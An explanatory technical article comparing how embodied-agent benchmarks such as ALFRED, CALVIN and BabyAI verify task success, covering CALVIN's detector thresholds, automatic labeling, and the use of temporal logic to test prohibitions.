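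Heating the potato on the stove should also fail. Ai2's *receptacle object types*, a list of which objects fit in or on which others, allows a potato in a pan and a pan on a stove burner. The simulator then heats and cooks the potato, but turning on a burner doesn't add anything to ALFRED's list of heated objects. The goal sentence "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" doesn't mention the microwave, though an instruction for one stage may well do so, since the worker saw the planner use it.

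Examining an object in light doesn't change the object, so ALFRED checks this task differently. At the end of the episode, the agent has to be holding an object of the right kind, and a lamp of the right kind has to be on and visible to the agent. Holding the object and having the lamp on are separate goal conditions. The agent doesn't have to point its camera at the object for any length of time. If it puts the object down or switches off the lamp before it stops, the task no longer counts as done.

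### Do the directives match the tasks?

People write the sentences, but the test comes from the parameters, so the two can disagree. To guard against this, Shridhar and colleagues paid at least two new workers to read the three directives for each demonstration without seeing the video. The workers judged whether all three described the same actions and, if not, which one differed most. A third worker could break a tie. If a majority picked the same directive, the researchers removed it and had someone else describe the demonstration again.

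The directives that failed this comparison typically named the wrong object, such as an egg instead of a potato, or gave the wrong direction, such as left instead of right. The method is good at catching a mistake made by one worker out of three. It can't catch a mistake that all three made, such as taking a potato for an egg, because the validators had neither the video nor the goal to check the sentences against.

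A test with human players gives more direct evidence. Five people each attempted 20 tasks, using directives drawn at random from the part of the test set whose rooms don't appear in training. After practicing in the simulator, they controlled the agent with a keyboard and mouse, with the same actions and limits as a trained policy. They completed 91 of the 100 tasks. Their path-weighted success rate was about 86%, so they took only slightly more steps than the planner.

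The paper doesn't explain why the other nine attempts failed. A player may have misunderstood the directive, run into too many walls, or done what the directive asked but still failed the check. Since 91 of the 100 attempts passed, the check wrongly rejected at most nine. With only 100 attempts, the success rate for all directives could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

The result is good evidence that people can usually work out from a directive how to pass the check, but weaker evidence that they could do so from the goal sentence alone. A directive also contains an instruction for each stage, based on what the planner did, and players who follow these will tend to slice before heating and to use the microwave. The players therefore had little reason to try the methods that the check is most likely to reject. Their score also doesn't show how often the check would pass behavior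 that no speaker would accept, because people trying to follow a directive rarely behave that way.

### The same goals in text

ALFRED's goals don't depend on its written instructions, so researchers can write new instructions for the same goals. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) provides text versions of ALFRED's rooms. The agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "go to fridge 1". ALFWorld keeps six of the seven task types, all but Stack & Place.

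In ALFWorld, a program writes the instruction by inserting the task's parameters into a template. *ExpeL* (2023), a paper on agents that learn from experience, gives the example "cool some pan and put it in countertop". The grammar is clumsy because the same template is used for every receptacle, but "some" makes it clear that any pan will do, which may not be clear when a worker writes "the pan". ALFWorld is closer to BabyAI than to ALFRED in that its instruction and goal come from the same parameters.

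ALFWorld also simplifies the actions. In ExpeL's example, the agent opens the fridge and then types "cool pan 1 with fridge 1". That one command replaces putting the pan inside, closing the door and taking the pan out again, so the pan never leaves the agent's hands. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) lists the rules for these commands. The agent must be holding the object and standing at a microwave to heat it, a fridge to cool it or a sink basin to clean it. The microwave or fridge can stay closed.

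If an agent heats an object and then cools it, ALFWorld treats the object as cool and no longer hot, whereas ALFRED would apparently have it on both its list of heated objects and its list of cooled objects. An agent that heats a potato, cools it and puts it on the counter would therefore fail a heating task in ALFWorld but pass the corresponding one in ALFRED.

*EmbodiedBench* (2025) reuses ALFRED's tasks. The agent still sees camera images but acts through eight kinds of high-level command, such as "find" and "pick up". The simulator code it builds on couldn't handle Pick Two & Place, because it couldn't tell apart objects of the same kind. EmbodiedBench added numbers to the object names, as in "find a cabinet_2", so it could include all seven task types. For some tests, the language model GPT-4o helped write new instructions that require common sense or have more complex wording.

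## How does CALVIN detect that a robot did what it was told?

CALVIN, like ALFRED, pairs instructions written by people with tests written by programmers. ALFRED checks the final state of the room, whereas CALVIN checks how the desk has changed since the robot received its instruction. Mees and colleagues call the program that does this the task detector, and they use it to score policies and to label their training data.

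### The desk, the arm and the 34 tasks

The robot is a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a seven-jointed arm whose gripper has two parallel fingers. It faces a desk that has a drawer and a cabinet with a sliding door. A button toggles a green light, and a switch controls a yellow bulb. Three rectangular blocks of different shapes, one red, one blue and one pink, can lie on the desk, in the cabinet or in the drawer.

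CALVIN has four versions of this scene, called A, B, C and D. They differ in their textures and in the positions of the sliding door, drawer, button and switch. In the hardest setting, a policy is trained in A, B and C and tested in D.

The policy sends the arm 30 actions a second. It can use images from a fixed camera and from one on the gripper, as well as depth, touch and the arm's joint positions. The simulator could also supply the exact positions of the blocks, but Mees and colleagues don't give these to the policy, because a real robot wouldn't have them. The detector does use them, for example to measure how far a block has moved.

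Of the 34 tasks, 21 involve a block of a particular color. The robot has to turn or push it left or right, or lift it from the table, the cabinet or the drawer. The other 13 are moving the sliding door left or right, opening and closing the drawer, placing a held block in the cabinet or the drawer, pushing a block into the drawer, stacking, unstacking, and turning each of the two lights on and off.

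### Comparing two records of the desk

At any moment, the simulator can produce a record of the desk. For each block, the record includes its position, orientation, speed and everything it is touching. It also includes the positions of the door and drawer, whether each light is on, and what the gripper is touching.

The detector takes two of these records, one from the start of a stretch of behavior and one from the end. Each task has a function that returns true or false for the pair, and the detector returns the names of all the tasks whose functions return true. If the arm opens the drawer and turns on the bulb between the two records, the detector returns both names.

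A handful of general functions cover all 34 tasks, because the code fills in the details separately. For example, one function handles every push. For "push red block right", it receives the red block, a direction and a distance, and computes roughly this:

```
moved   = x(red block, last) - x(red block, first)
success = moved > 0.10 and on_surface(first) and on_surface(last)
```

Here x is the position in meters, counted to the right as seen by someone facing the desk.

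The comparison takes the same amount of work whether the two records are two seconds or two minutes apart. The program can also check old recordings. It restores the simulator to the first recorded state, reads the record, does the same for the last state, and compares the two records.

Most tasks therefore require a certain amount of change rather than a particular final state of the desk. To pass "open drawer", the robot has to pull the drawer out at least 10 centimeters from where it started, so a drawer that starts 3 centimeters open has to reach at least 13 centimeters.

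### The thresholds

Mees and colleagues give these conditions for the 34 tasks:

| Task | Number of tasks | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate a block left or right | 6 | The block turns more than 60° around the vertical axis, and no more than 30° around either horizontal axis |
| Push a block left or right | 6 | The block moves more than 10 cm in that direction and touches a surface in both states |
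| Move the sliding door left or right | 2 | The door moves at least 12 cm |
| Open or close the drawer | 2 | The drawer moves at least 10 cm |
| Lift a block from the table | 3 | The gripper holds the block at least 5 cm higher than before, and wasn't touching it in the first state |
| Lift a block from the cabinet | 3 | The same, but 3 cm |
| Lift a block from the drawer | 3 | The same as from the table, 5 cm |
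| Place a block in the cabinet or drawer | 2 | The gripper holds the block in the air in the first state, and the block is in the cabinet or drawer in the last |
| Push a block into the drawer | 1 | The block touches the table in the first state and is in the drawer in the last |
| Stack blocks | 1 | A block ends up on top of another, and the gripper isn't touching it in the last state |
| Unstack blocks | 1 | A block leaves the top of another, and the gripper wasn't touching it in the first state |
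| Turn a light on or off | 4 | The light changes from off to on, or from on to off |

The paper doesn't give reasons for its numbers, but most have an obvious use. A gripper that brushes past a block may shift it by a centimeter or two, and the 10-centimeter threshold keeps this from counting as a push. The threshold for the cabinet is lower, probably because there is limited space above a block inside it.

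The tilt limit in the rotation tasks rules out a block that has fallen over, because tipping a block onto its side turns it 90° around a horizontal axis, three times what the test allows. The released code adds a distance limit, so a block that has moved more than 10 centimeters doesn't count as rotated. A push has to exceed 10 centimeters, so the same movement can't count as both a rotation and a push.

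The detector measures only the net rotation between the two states. A block turned 270° clockwise ends in the same orientation as one turned 90° counterclockwise, so if the detector ran only at the end of the 270° turn, it would register a rotation to the left.

### What the contact conditions exclude

Distance alone can't distinguish some of the tasks. A robot that picks up a block and holds it 10 centimeters to the left has moved it far enough for a push, and a block that rises 5 centimeters may be resting on another block instead of hanging from the gripper. CALVIN tells such cases apart by also checking what is touching what.

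For a push, the block has to touch a surface in both the start and end states, which excludes a block that the gripper is holding in the air. The code is a little stricter than the paper's wording, because it requires the block to still be touching everything it touched at the start, apart from the gripper. A block that slides off the table into the drawer doesn't pass as a sideways push, since it no longer touches the tabletop. The condition doesn't cover the states in between, when the robot may have carried the block instead of pushing it.

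For a lift, the code checks contacts at both ends:

- In the first state, the block must touch the table, the cabinet or the drawer, depending on the task. This is how the detector distinguishes "lift red block drawer" from "lift red block table", since the movement upward may be identical.
- In the last state, the block must touch the gripper and nothing else. This excludes a block that is leaning on the side of the drawer or resting on another block, and also one that the arm has flicked into the air.

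For lifting, the paper also requires that the gripper not be touching the block in the first state. This would exclude a stretch of behavior that begins with the fingers already around the block, where the robot only has to raise its arm. In the released code, however, this check is disabled. The project's changelog records new success criteria for pushing and lifting on February 7, 2022, which may be when the check was disabled. One reason to drop the condition is that a robot often still has its gripper against a block after pushing it. If the next instruction were to lift that block, the robot would fail even if it lifted the block correctly, because it was already touching it in the first state.

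A placing task starts with a block already lifted. In the first state, the gripper must be touching only that block, and the block must be touching only the gripper. In the last state, the block must be touching the cabinet or drawer, and the gripper must have released it. The checking function has no setting for color, so it tests whichever block the gripper was holding.

Pushing a block into the drawer and placing one there both end with a block in the drawer, so the detector distinguishes them by the first state. For pushing, the block must start out touching only the table, whereas for placing it must start in the air. Pushing also requires that the gripper isn't touching the block in the first or last state. Any of the three blocks can be the one pushed.

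The test for stacking identifies the top block by what it touches, not by its height. A block counts as stacked if it touched no other block in the first state and touches only other blocks in the last. This rules out the lower block in a stack and blocks standing side by side, because they also touch the table. It also rules out a block that the gripper is holding against the top of another, because that block touches the gripper.

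Stacking and unstacking are the only tasks with a condition on speed. The upper block must be moving slower than 1 meter per second in every direction, and its spin has a similar limit. This excludes a block that hits another at high speed, but the limit is loose enough that a block still wobbling or slowly sliding off would pass. A block dropped from rest reaches 1 meter per second only after falling about 5 centimeters.

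The check for unstacking is the reverse of the check for stacking. A block that touched only other blocks in the first state must touch no other block in the last. Since the block must start out touching only other blocks, the gripper can't already be holding it when the task begins. Lifting the block off and knocking it down both count as success, as Mees and colleagues intended.

For the lights, the code checks whether the light has changed, regardless of the position of the button or switch. The paper's two lists of tasks differ on whether the switch goes up or down to turn on the bulb, but this doesn't affect the check. In the simulator, the bulb is on whenever the switch is past the middle of its range. The green light changes each time the robot presses the button past the middle, so pressing it twice leaves the light as it was.

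### The detector also labels the training data

CALVIN's training data began without any instructions. Three people wearing virtual-reality headsets controlled the arm for a total of 24 hours, about six in each version of the scene. They knew nothing about the 34 tasks, and Mees and colleagues told them only to explore the environment without dropping objects from the table. They recorded about 2.4 million steps, in which they opened drawers, moved blocks and sometimes did nothing in particular.

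To learn to follow instructions, a policy needs some of this behavior to be paired with text. In earlier work with similar data, people wrote descriptions of recorded clips. Mees and colleagues instead collected sentences for each task and used the detector to match them to clips. The paper's main text gives the number of sentences as over 400, while the appendix gives 389 different ones, or about eleven per task. The sentences for "open drawer" include "grasp the handle of the drawer and open it" and "go open the drawer".

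The labeling program works as follows:

1. It picks a random clip of 64 frames, a little over two seconds long.
2. The detector compares the first and last frames. If no task has been completed, the program discards the clip.
3. The detector also checks the first half of the clip. If any task was completed there, the program discards the clip.
4. The program picks one of the sentences for the completed task at random and attaches it to the clip.

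Suppose the drawer is closed at frame 1, open 1 centimeter at frame 32, and open 14 centimeters at frame 64. It has moved more than 10 centimeters over the whole clip but not in the first half, so the program labels the clip "open drawer". If the program picks a clip that starts 20 frames later, and the drawer is already open 11 centimeters at the middle of that clip, it discards the clip. This rule tends to keep clips in which the arm is still moving toward the handle at the start. A policy needs to learn to reach the handle too, because its arm may be anywhere when it receives the instruction at test time.

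Mees and colleagues labeled only 1% of the recorded data, to imitate a real laboratory, where describing everything the robots do would be impractical. The policy they tested learned from the unlabeled clips by taking the last image of each as the goal and imitating the actions that led there. It then learned from the labeled clips to treat a sentence as a goal in the same way.

The training data and the test use the same definition of each task. If a person carried the red block 12 centimeters to the left and set it down, the detector can label the clip "push red block left". A policy that learns to carry blocks from such clips will pass the test for pushing them. One of the sentences for rotation is "rotate the red block 90 degrees to the right", and the detector can attach it to a clip in which the block turned only 65°.

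CALVIN uses the same detector to label training data and to check success, so a policy never has to learn one meaning of "push" and then pass a test for another. This also removes a way of finding mistakes. An ALFRED worker who saw something odd in the video of a demonstration could have written it down, but CALVIN's labeling doesn't require anyone to watch the clip. If a condition in the detector is wrong, the training data will be wrong in the same way, and a policy that has learned the mistake will get a good score.

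Automatic labeling can also go wrong on a large scale. In September 2022, Mees and colleagues announced that the datasets covering three and four versions of the scene had wrong language annotations. They also reported a bug in how the environment's code generated the numerical representations of sentences, but reported no fault in the success conditions. Anyone who had downloaded the data earlier had to replace the affected files.

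### One instruction at a time, then five in a row

CALVIN has two tests. The simpler one gives the policy one instruction per attempt, with ten attempts at each of the 34 tasks. Each attempt begins from the first state of a recorded demonstration that the policy has never seen, which guarantees that the task is possible. The wording of the instructions is also new, but the tasks are the same as in training.

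When a test starts from a demonstration, the arm is where a person had it about two seconds before completing the task. It is often already on its way to the right object, which a policy could use as a clue. In the longer test, the simulator puts the arm in a neutral position before each chain of instructions, so that the policy has to depend on the words. It doesn't reset the arm between instructions in a chain, so the robot starts each later one from wherever it finished the last.

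The longer test has 1,000 chains of five tasks. One example is to open the drawer, push a block into it, pick the block up from the drawer, stack it on another block and close the drawer. Mees and colleagues generated the chains by program and removed three kinds:

- Impossible chains, such as closing the drawer and then placing a block in it.
- Chains that go in circles, such as moving the sliding door right, left and right again.
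- Chains with two very similar tasks, such as pushing the blue block left and then the red block left.

Since each new instruction depends on passing the one before, a policy that fails the second never gets to try the other three. Suppose a policy completes each instruction with probability *p*, whatever happened before. It then completes the first *k* instructions with probability *p*ᵏ, and the average number it completes in a chain is

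*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵

With *p* = 0.9, the policy finishes all five instructions in 59% of chains and completes 3.69 on average, but with *p* = 0.5 those figures fall to about 3% and 0.97. The test therefore magnifies both small differences between policies and errors by the detector. If a condition wrongly rejects an attempt at an early instruction, the policy loses the rest of the chain.

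In a chain of tasks, a policy also has to start each new task with the desk as the last one left it. Opening the drawer by only 10 centimeters passes the test, but may leave little room to put a block inside in the next task.

### When the detector runs

CALVIN defines a task as a change between two states, but this definition doesn't specify which state counts as the last. ALFRED uses the state in which the agent stops. A CALVIN policy can't signal that it has finished, because its actions only move the arm and open or close the gripper.

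The released code runs the success test repeatedly. In a reinforcement learning example from Mees and colleagues, the robot has to move the sliding door to the left. The program records the state of the desk at the start, compares it with the current state after every action, and ends the episode with a reward of 10 as soon as the test passes. Evaluation on chains of instructions appears to work the same way, except that the robot gets the next instruction instead of a reward.

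In effect, an attempt succeeds if *P*(*s*₀, *s*ₜ) is true for at least one *t* before time runs out, where *s*₀ is the state when the instruction arrived and *s*ₜ is the state after *t* actions. The state has to hold for only one action, or a thirtieth of a second. If the gripper pinches a block by its edge, raises it 5 centimeters and immediately drops it, the attempt still counts as a successful lift.

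Run this way, a two-state check behaves much like an event check, since it passes a result that the robot undoes a moment later.

The labeling program uses the detector with the same conditions as the policy test, but a policy being tested has many more chances to meet them. The labeling program tests the last frame of a clip it has already chosen, so a block that was in the air only briefly will usually be back on the table by then. A few clips will happen to end at the right moment, but the program doesn't search for them.

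Other software that uses CALVIN also counts a single moment of success. In *RL with CALVIN Benchmark*, a guide to improving two existing robot policies, π₀ and π₀.₅, by reinforcement learning, RLinf calls the task success rate "success_once".

### Two instructions from start to verdict

Suppose a chain includes the instructions "lift the blue block from the table" and "put the grasped object in the drawer", and the drawer is already open. Positions are in centimeters to the right, forward and up from the middle of the desk's front edge. The open drawer sticks out below that edge, toward the robot.

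| Actions so far | Position of the blue block | What the block touches | Task under test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 20, 2) | table | lift | the program saves the first state |
| 35 | (10, 20, 2) | table, gripper | lift | false: the block hasn't risen |
| 42 | (10, 20, 5) | gripper | lift | false: it has risen only 3 cm |
| 46 | (10, 19, 8) | gripper | lift | true: it has risen 6 cm |
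| 46 | (10, 19, 8) | gripper | place | the program saves a new first state |
| 90 | (5, −8, −6) | gripper, drawer | place | false: the gripper is still touching it |
| 95 | (5, −8, −6) | drawer | place | true |

After 46 actions, the block is more than 5 centimeters above where it started and touches only the gripper, so the lift passes. The policy immediately receives its next instruction, to place the block, while the block is still in the air. The state at that moment becomes the first state for the placing check, because the check requires the gripper to be holding the block in the first state. If the check used the state from the beginning of the chain, when the block was on the table, no attempt at placing it could pass.

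Suppose the block slips out of the gripper after 50 actions and falls back onto the table. The lift still counts, since the detector has already reported it. The robot can also still complete the second instruction by picking the block up again, putting it in the drawer and letting go. The fall doesn't affect the result, because the new first state and the last state are the same as before in every respect the detector checks.

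The robot can also recover from picking up the wrong block. If it lifts the red block first, the test for the blue block stays false and the episode continues, so the robot can still put the red block down and lift the blue one before time runs out. It passes even if it drops the red block into the drawer along the way, because the test for lifting the blue block doesn't involve the red one.

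## What can the instructions say, and what can they not?

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues put the number of possible BabyAI instructions at 2.48 × 10^19, while ALFRED has 25,743 directives and CALVIN has about 400 sentences. But nearly all of BabyAI's instructions differ only in how they describe objects, and its language can't express many everyday requests, such as doing one thing without doing another. Instructions in ALFRED and CALVIN can contain any English words, but the two benchmarks test only a small set of goals.

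### Counting BabyAI's instructions

A description in BabyAI has an article, an object type and, optionally, a color and a location, as in "the red ball on your left". With two articles, seven options for color (six colors or none) and five for location (four phrases or none), each object type has 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions. The four types have 280 in total, 210 for portable objects and 70 for doors.

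These descriptions fill the slots in four kinds of clause:

| Clause | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "go to" any object | 4 × 70 | 280 |
| "pick up" a portable object | 3 × 70 | 210 |
| "open" a door | 1 × 70 | 70 |
| "put" a portable object "next to" any object | 210 × 280 | 58,800 |
| All clauses | | 59,360 |

A part of an instruction is one of 59,360 clauses or two of them joined by "and", which gives 59,360 + 59,360² = 3,523,668,960 possible parts. An instruction is one part or two parts joined by "then" or "after you". With two connectors to choose from, there are 2 × 3,523,668,960² ≈ 2.48 × 10^19 two-part instructions, and adding the 3.5 billion one-part instructions doesn't change the rounded total.

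"Put" clauses make up 99% of all clauses because only they have two descriptions. About 96% of the possible instructions therefore consist of four "put" clauses. Without the descriptions, the four verbs and the connectors give 4 + 4² = 20 kinds of part and 20 + 2 × 20² = 820 kinds of instruction.

Many of the sentences also have the same test for success. An instruction with four "put" clauses contains eight descriptions. Under the early verifier, which treated "a" and "the" as the same, changing the articles gives 2⁸ = 256 sentences with the same meaning. Swapping the clauses around each "and" multiplies this by four, and rewriting "A, then B" as "B after you A" doubles it again. A typical instruction is therefore one of 2,048 sentences with the same test.

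### What BabyAI's language lacks

The language is still in use. *Minari* (2026), a library of training data for reinforcement learning, includes 170 datasets that cover every BabyAI level. None of their instructions can express the following:

| What is missing | A sentence BabyAI can't form | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Pick up a ball that isn't red" | One more rule for matching objects |
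| "Every" | "Open every door" | The state of all the doors at the end |
| Numbers | "Put two balls next to the box" | A count of the balls beside the box |
| "Or" | "Go to the red ball or the blue box" | Two tests, either of which is enough |
| Conditions | "If the red door is locked, pick up the red key" | The state of the door when the condition applies |
| Prohibitions | "Fetch the ball without opening the red door" | Every state in the episode |
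| Keeping something true | "Keep the green door closed" | Every state in the episode |
| Manner | "Zigzag to the ball" | The agent's path |
| Degree | "Open the door halfway" | A door with more positions |
| Relations inside a description | "Pick up the key next to the blue box" | The positions of both objects |

BabyAI can imitate a few of these. A ball of any color satisfies the instruction to go to "a ball", so the phrase works like an "or" over all the colors, but no instruction can limit the choice to red and blue balls. Repeating a clause can't specify a number, because an agent told to "go to a ball and go to a ball" can satisfy both clauses with the same ball. BabyAI uses "next to" only to say where an object should go. A description can locate an object relative to the agent's starting position but not relative to another object.

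Most of these gaps don't come from the simulator, which already records the position of every object and the state of every door. A programmer could add "every" or "or" with a few lines of code. Degree is the exception, since a door in the grid can't be half open. Instructions that prohibit something, specify how to do a task, or require keeping something true need a different kind of check.

### Any words, but few tests

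An ALFRED worker could have written any sentence in the table above, but the test would still have been one of the seven task types with its parameters filled in. ALFRED can test for two objects of the same kind, but not for three or for all of them. If a worker had written "rinse the mug without splashing the counter", the agent would have received the whole sentence, but the last four words would not have affected its score.

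Workers were describing videos of successful demonstrations, so they had little reason to add prohibitions or conditions. The test still doesn't check much of what they wrote, such as the details in each stage's instructions about which way to turn and where to stand.

CALVIN tests 34 tasks, and again the wording of an instruction doesn't affect the success check. A robot told to open the drawer "slowly" or "halfway" would pass after moving it 10 centimeters in any manner. CALVIN can test whether a robot does several things in order, but it gives the instructions one at a time instead of joining them with a word such as "then".

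### A prohibition that no final-state check can test

Suppose a BabyAI agent could receive the instruction "fetch the ball without opening the red door". Linear temporal logic, a notation for describing how things change over time, can express this exactly. Let *ball* mean that the agent is carrying the ball, and *door* mean that the red door is open. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Two more operators are needed:

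- **F** *p* ("eventually *p*") is true of an episode if *p* is true at one or more steps.
- **G** *p* ("always *p*") is true of an episode if *p* is true at every step.

The instruction is then:

**F** *ball* ∧ **G** ¬*door*

Suppose the agent starts in front of the closed red door, with the ball two squares to its right. The table compares a direct route to the ball with one on which the agent first opens and closes the door.

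| Step | Direct route | Door open? | Carrying the ball? | Route with the door | Door open? | Carrying the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | no | no | start | no | no |
| 1 | turn right | no | no | toggle door | **yes** | no |
| 2 | forward | no | no | toggle door | no | no |
| 3 | pick up | no | yes | turn right | no | no |
| 4 | | | | forward | no | no |
| 5 | | | | pick up | no | yes |

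The formula is true of the direct route and false of the other, but both routes end with the agent in the same square, facing the same way and carrying the ball, with the door closed. A final-state check uses only that last state, so whatever conditions it tests, it must either pass both routes or fail both.

A two-state check has the same problem, because the routes also begin in the same state. An event check that accepts the direct route must do so because of one of that route's three steps. The other route includes all three steps in the same order, so the event check would accept it too, as would a list of event checks like BabyAI's.

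This argument applies to any forbidden action that the agent can undo. If the action leaves a permanent trace, a final-state check may be enough. In ALFRED, for example, an agent can't put a sliced potato back together, so a final-state check could test whether the agent obeyed "don't slice the potato".

The simulator can also record past events in its state. If the state recorded whether the red door had ever been open, a final-state check could require that the agent is carrying the ball and that the door has never been open. ALFRED's lists of heated, cooled and cleaned objects work this way.

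An automaton is a more general version of such a record. It is always in one of a fixed set of conditions, and a table of rules determines when it moves from one to another:

| Current condition | What happens | Next condition |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The red door opens | Failed |
| Waiting | The agent picks up the ball | Succeeded |
| Waiting | Anything else | Waiting |
| Failed | Anything | Failed |

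BabyAI's verifier is already close to this, since it tracks which clause it is testing. But it has no "Failed" condition, so an episode fails only when it reaches the time limit.

### What each kind of check can test

Each kind of check uses a different part of the trajectory, and this limits the instructions it can test:

| Check | What determines the verdict | An instruction it can test | An instruction it can't test |
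|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The last state | "Leave the drawer open" | "Open the drawer 10 centimeters further" |
| Two-state check | The first and last states | "Open the drawer 10 centimeters further" | "Open the drawer and close it again" |
| Event check | A single step | "Pick up the ball" | "Go to the ball, then pick up the key" |
| Ordered list of event checks | Several steps, in order | "Go to the ball, then pick up the key" | "Fetch the ball without opening the red door" |
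| Check on the whole trajectory | Every state and action | "Fetch the ball without opening the red door" | "Open the drawer quietly", if the simulator doesn't record sound |

A two-state check can test everything a final-state check can, because it can ignore the first state. Event checks and final-state checks can each test something the other can't. An event check can test whether the agent picked up the ball at some point, even if the ball is back on the floor at the end, but it can't test whether a drawer stays open until the end, because the agent might close it later.

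CALVIN runs a two-state check after every action, but this doesn't help with prohibitions. If a robot briefly turns on a light and then opens the drawer, the drawer test still passes.

### Instructions written as formulas

Some researchers have given the agent a formula instead of an English instruction. Software can convert the formula into an automaton that checks whether the episode satisfies it. As in BabyAI, every instruction then comes with its own test, but these instructions can also include prohibitions and choices.

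León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a small language of this kind in grid worlds. It has symbols for "something different from", for "or" and for doing things in order. For example, a formula can require the agent to get something different from grass, then get grass, and then use either a workbench or a toolshed. The language needs no symbol for BabyAI's "and", because "A and B" can be written as "A then B, or B then A".

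In León and colleagues' paper, negation is weaker than a prohibition. An agent meets the goal "something different from grass" once it reaches any other object, even if it walked over grass on the way, so an event check is enough to verify success. León and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agent could apply "different from" to objects it had never seen the phrase used with. They report that it could learn to do this from only six training instructions, whereas earlier work on negation in English had needed about 100.

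Full temporal logic can express more kinds of goal than BabyAI's instructions can. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives its agent tasks that include conditions and alternatives, and its largest set has about 10^39 different tasks. As with BabyAI, that number comes mostly from combining parts, but some of the parts are goals of kinds that BabyAI lacks.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on harder formulas. Its definitions start from the operator "until". The formula *p* **U** *q* is true if *q* becomes true at some step and *p* is true at every step before that. The instruction about the red door could be written as ¬*door* **U** *ball*, which allows the agent to open the door once it has the ball. In BabyAI the episode would end when the agent got the ball, so the result would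 be the same under both versions.

One of their tasks takes place in a simulated warehouse, where *crate* means that the agent is carrying a crate and *region_b* means that it is in region B:

(*crate* → (*crate* **U** *region_b*)) **U** (*crate* ∧ *region_b* ∧ (*region_b* **U** (¬*crate* ∧ *region_b*)))

The arrow means "if … then". The part before the main "until" requires the agent to keep holding any crate it picks up until the agent reaches region B. The part after it requires the agent to bring a crate into the region and put it down there. Together, they require the agent to take a crate to region B without putting it down on the way. A final-state check could confirm that the crate was in region B, but not whether the agent had put it down on the way.

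The new agent completed this task in 95% of trials. Three other methods, including LTL2Action, completed it in between 6% and 67%, though some of their results varied widely between training runs. During training, the agent received a reward of 1 for completing a sequence of goals and −1 for doing something prohibited at the current step. BabyAI has no such penalty because its instructions contain no prohibitions.

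Temporal logic can also describe behavior that never ends, such as staying in a green area forever. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) compares it with reward machines, which are automata that assign rewards. Reward machines can express exactly the same patterns as regular expressions, a notation programmers use to search text, but not conditions on infinite sequences. This limit would hardly matter for BabyAI, ALFRED or CALVIN, since all their episodes end.

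A formula specifies exactly what the agent has to do, but following one doesn't require understanding natural language, so an agent that follows formulas perfectly may not understand the word "without".

### Prohibitions in English

HazardWorld, a benchmark that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, keeps the English. One half of it uses BabyAI's grid and adds tiles of lava, water and grass. The agent earns points by collecting a ball, a box and a key, and receives a sentence that restricts where it may go. Paid workers wrote 984 such sentences for the grid, of three kinds:

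- A budget limits how often the agent may step on something. One sentence allows it to walk on lava up to five times.
- A relational constraint sets a minimum distance, such as staying more than two steps away from water.
- A sequential constraint depends on what the agent did earlier, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

To show what a sentence saves its writer, Yang and colleagues give the mathematical form of "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". It adds up, over all steps *t*, the number of times the agent is on lava without having been on water earlier, and requires the total to be zero:

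Σₜ [on lava at *t*] × [not on water at any step before *t*] = 0

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The sum covers the whole path, so the benchmark can test restrictions that can't be checked from the last state alone.

HazardWorld's sentences, like ALFRED's, have no effect on the test. A worker saw the restriction first and then described it. The agent learns which objects to collect from its rewards, not from the sentence. HazardWorld can therefore test "don't walk on the lava", but it has no sentence that combines a goal with a prohibition, such as "fetch the ball without opening the red door". It measures the points an agent earns and the restrictions it breaks separately.

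Newer systems translate English instructions into a form that a program can monitor. *CEDAR* (2026) does this for an agent in the video game Minecraft. One instruction is to collect as many kinds of item as possible but dig for minerals only at night, and another is to explore without leaving a windswept forest. Both restrictions depend on things the game already records, the time and the type of terrain. CEDAR turns each restriction into an automaton that applies the whole time the agent works. Without the automaton, an agent that is supposed to sleep at night may start a long task by day and still be busy after dark. However, the translation can be wrong, a risk that BabyAI avoids.

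*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements to tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks for robot arms. The result, LIBERO-Constrained, has 49 tasks. Spatial requirements, such as keeping out of an area, apply in 23 of them. Another 8 have logical requirements, such as leaving an object untouched, and 11 have temporal ones, such as waiting or meeting a deadline. The other 7 combine several kinds.

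SmolVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, reached the basic goal in 35% of the tasks but also met the added requirements in only 14%. So in about three in five of the tasks that a check of the basic goal alone would count as successes, it broke part of the instruction. On the tasks with temporal requirements, it reached the goal in 36% and met the whole instruction in none.

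Torshizi and colleagues built a system that translates the instruction into signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measurements such as distance and time. The system met the whole instruction in 80% of the tasks. The comparison with SmolVLA isn't quite fair, because the new system read the positions of objects from the simulator.

Signal temporal logic also measures how well a robot met a requirement. Suppose a robot has to keep a cup at least 10 centimeters from a vase. At each moment, the score is the distance in centimeters minus 10, and the score for "always" is the lowest of these values. If the cup's closest distance from the vase is 13 centimeters, the score is 3, and if it is 8 centimeters, the score is −2. For "eventually", the score is the highest value, since the requirement only has to be met once.

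### Amounts

An instruction such as "open the drawer halfway" needs a test with an upper limit as well as a lower one. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ARNOLD*, built a benchmark around such instructions, noting that ALFRED and CALVIN have no goals of this kind. It has eight tasks for a simulated robot arm, and each has four possible amounts:

| Task | Amounts | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a bottle | 10, 20, 30 or 40 cm above the ground | ±5 cm |
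| Turn a bottle | 0°, 45°, 135° or 180° from upright | ±20° |
| Open a drawer or a cabinet | 25, 50, 75 or 100% | ±10 percentage points |
| Close a drawer or a cabinet | 0, 25, 50 or 75% | ±10 percentage points |
| Pour out water | 25, 50, 75 or 100% | ±10 percentage points |
| Pour water into another cup | 20, 40, 60 or 80% | ±10 percentage points |

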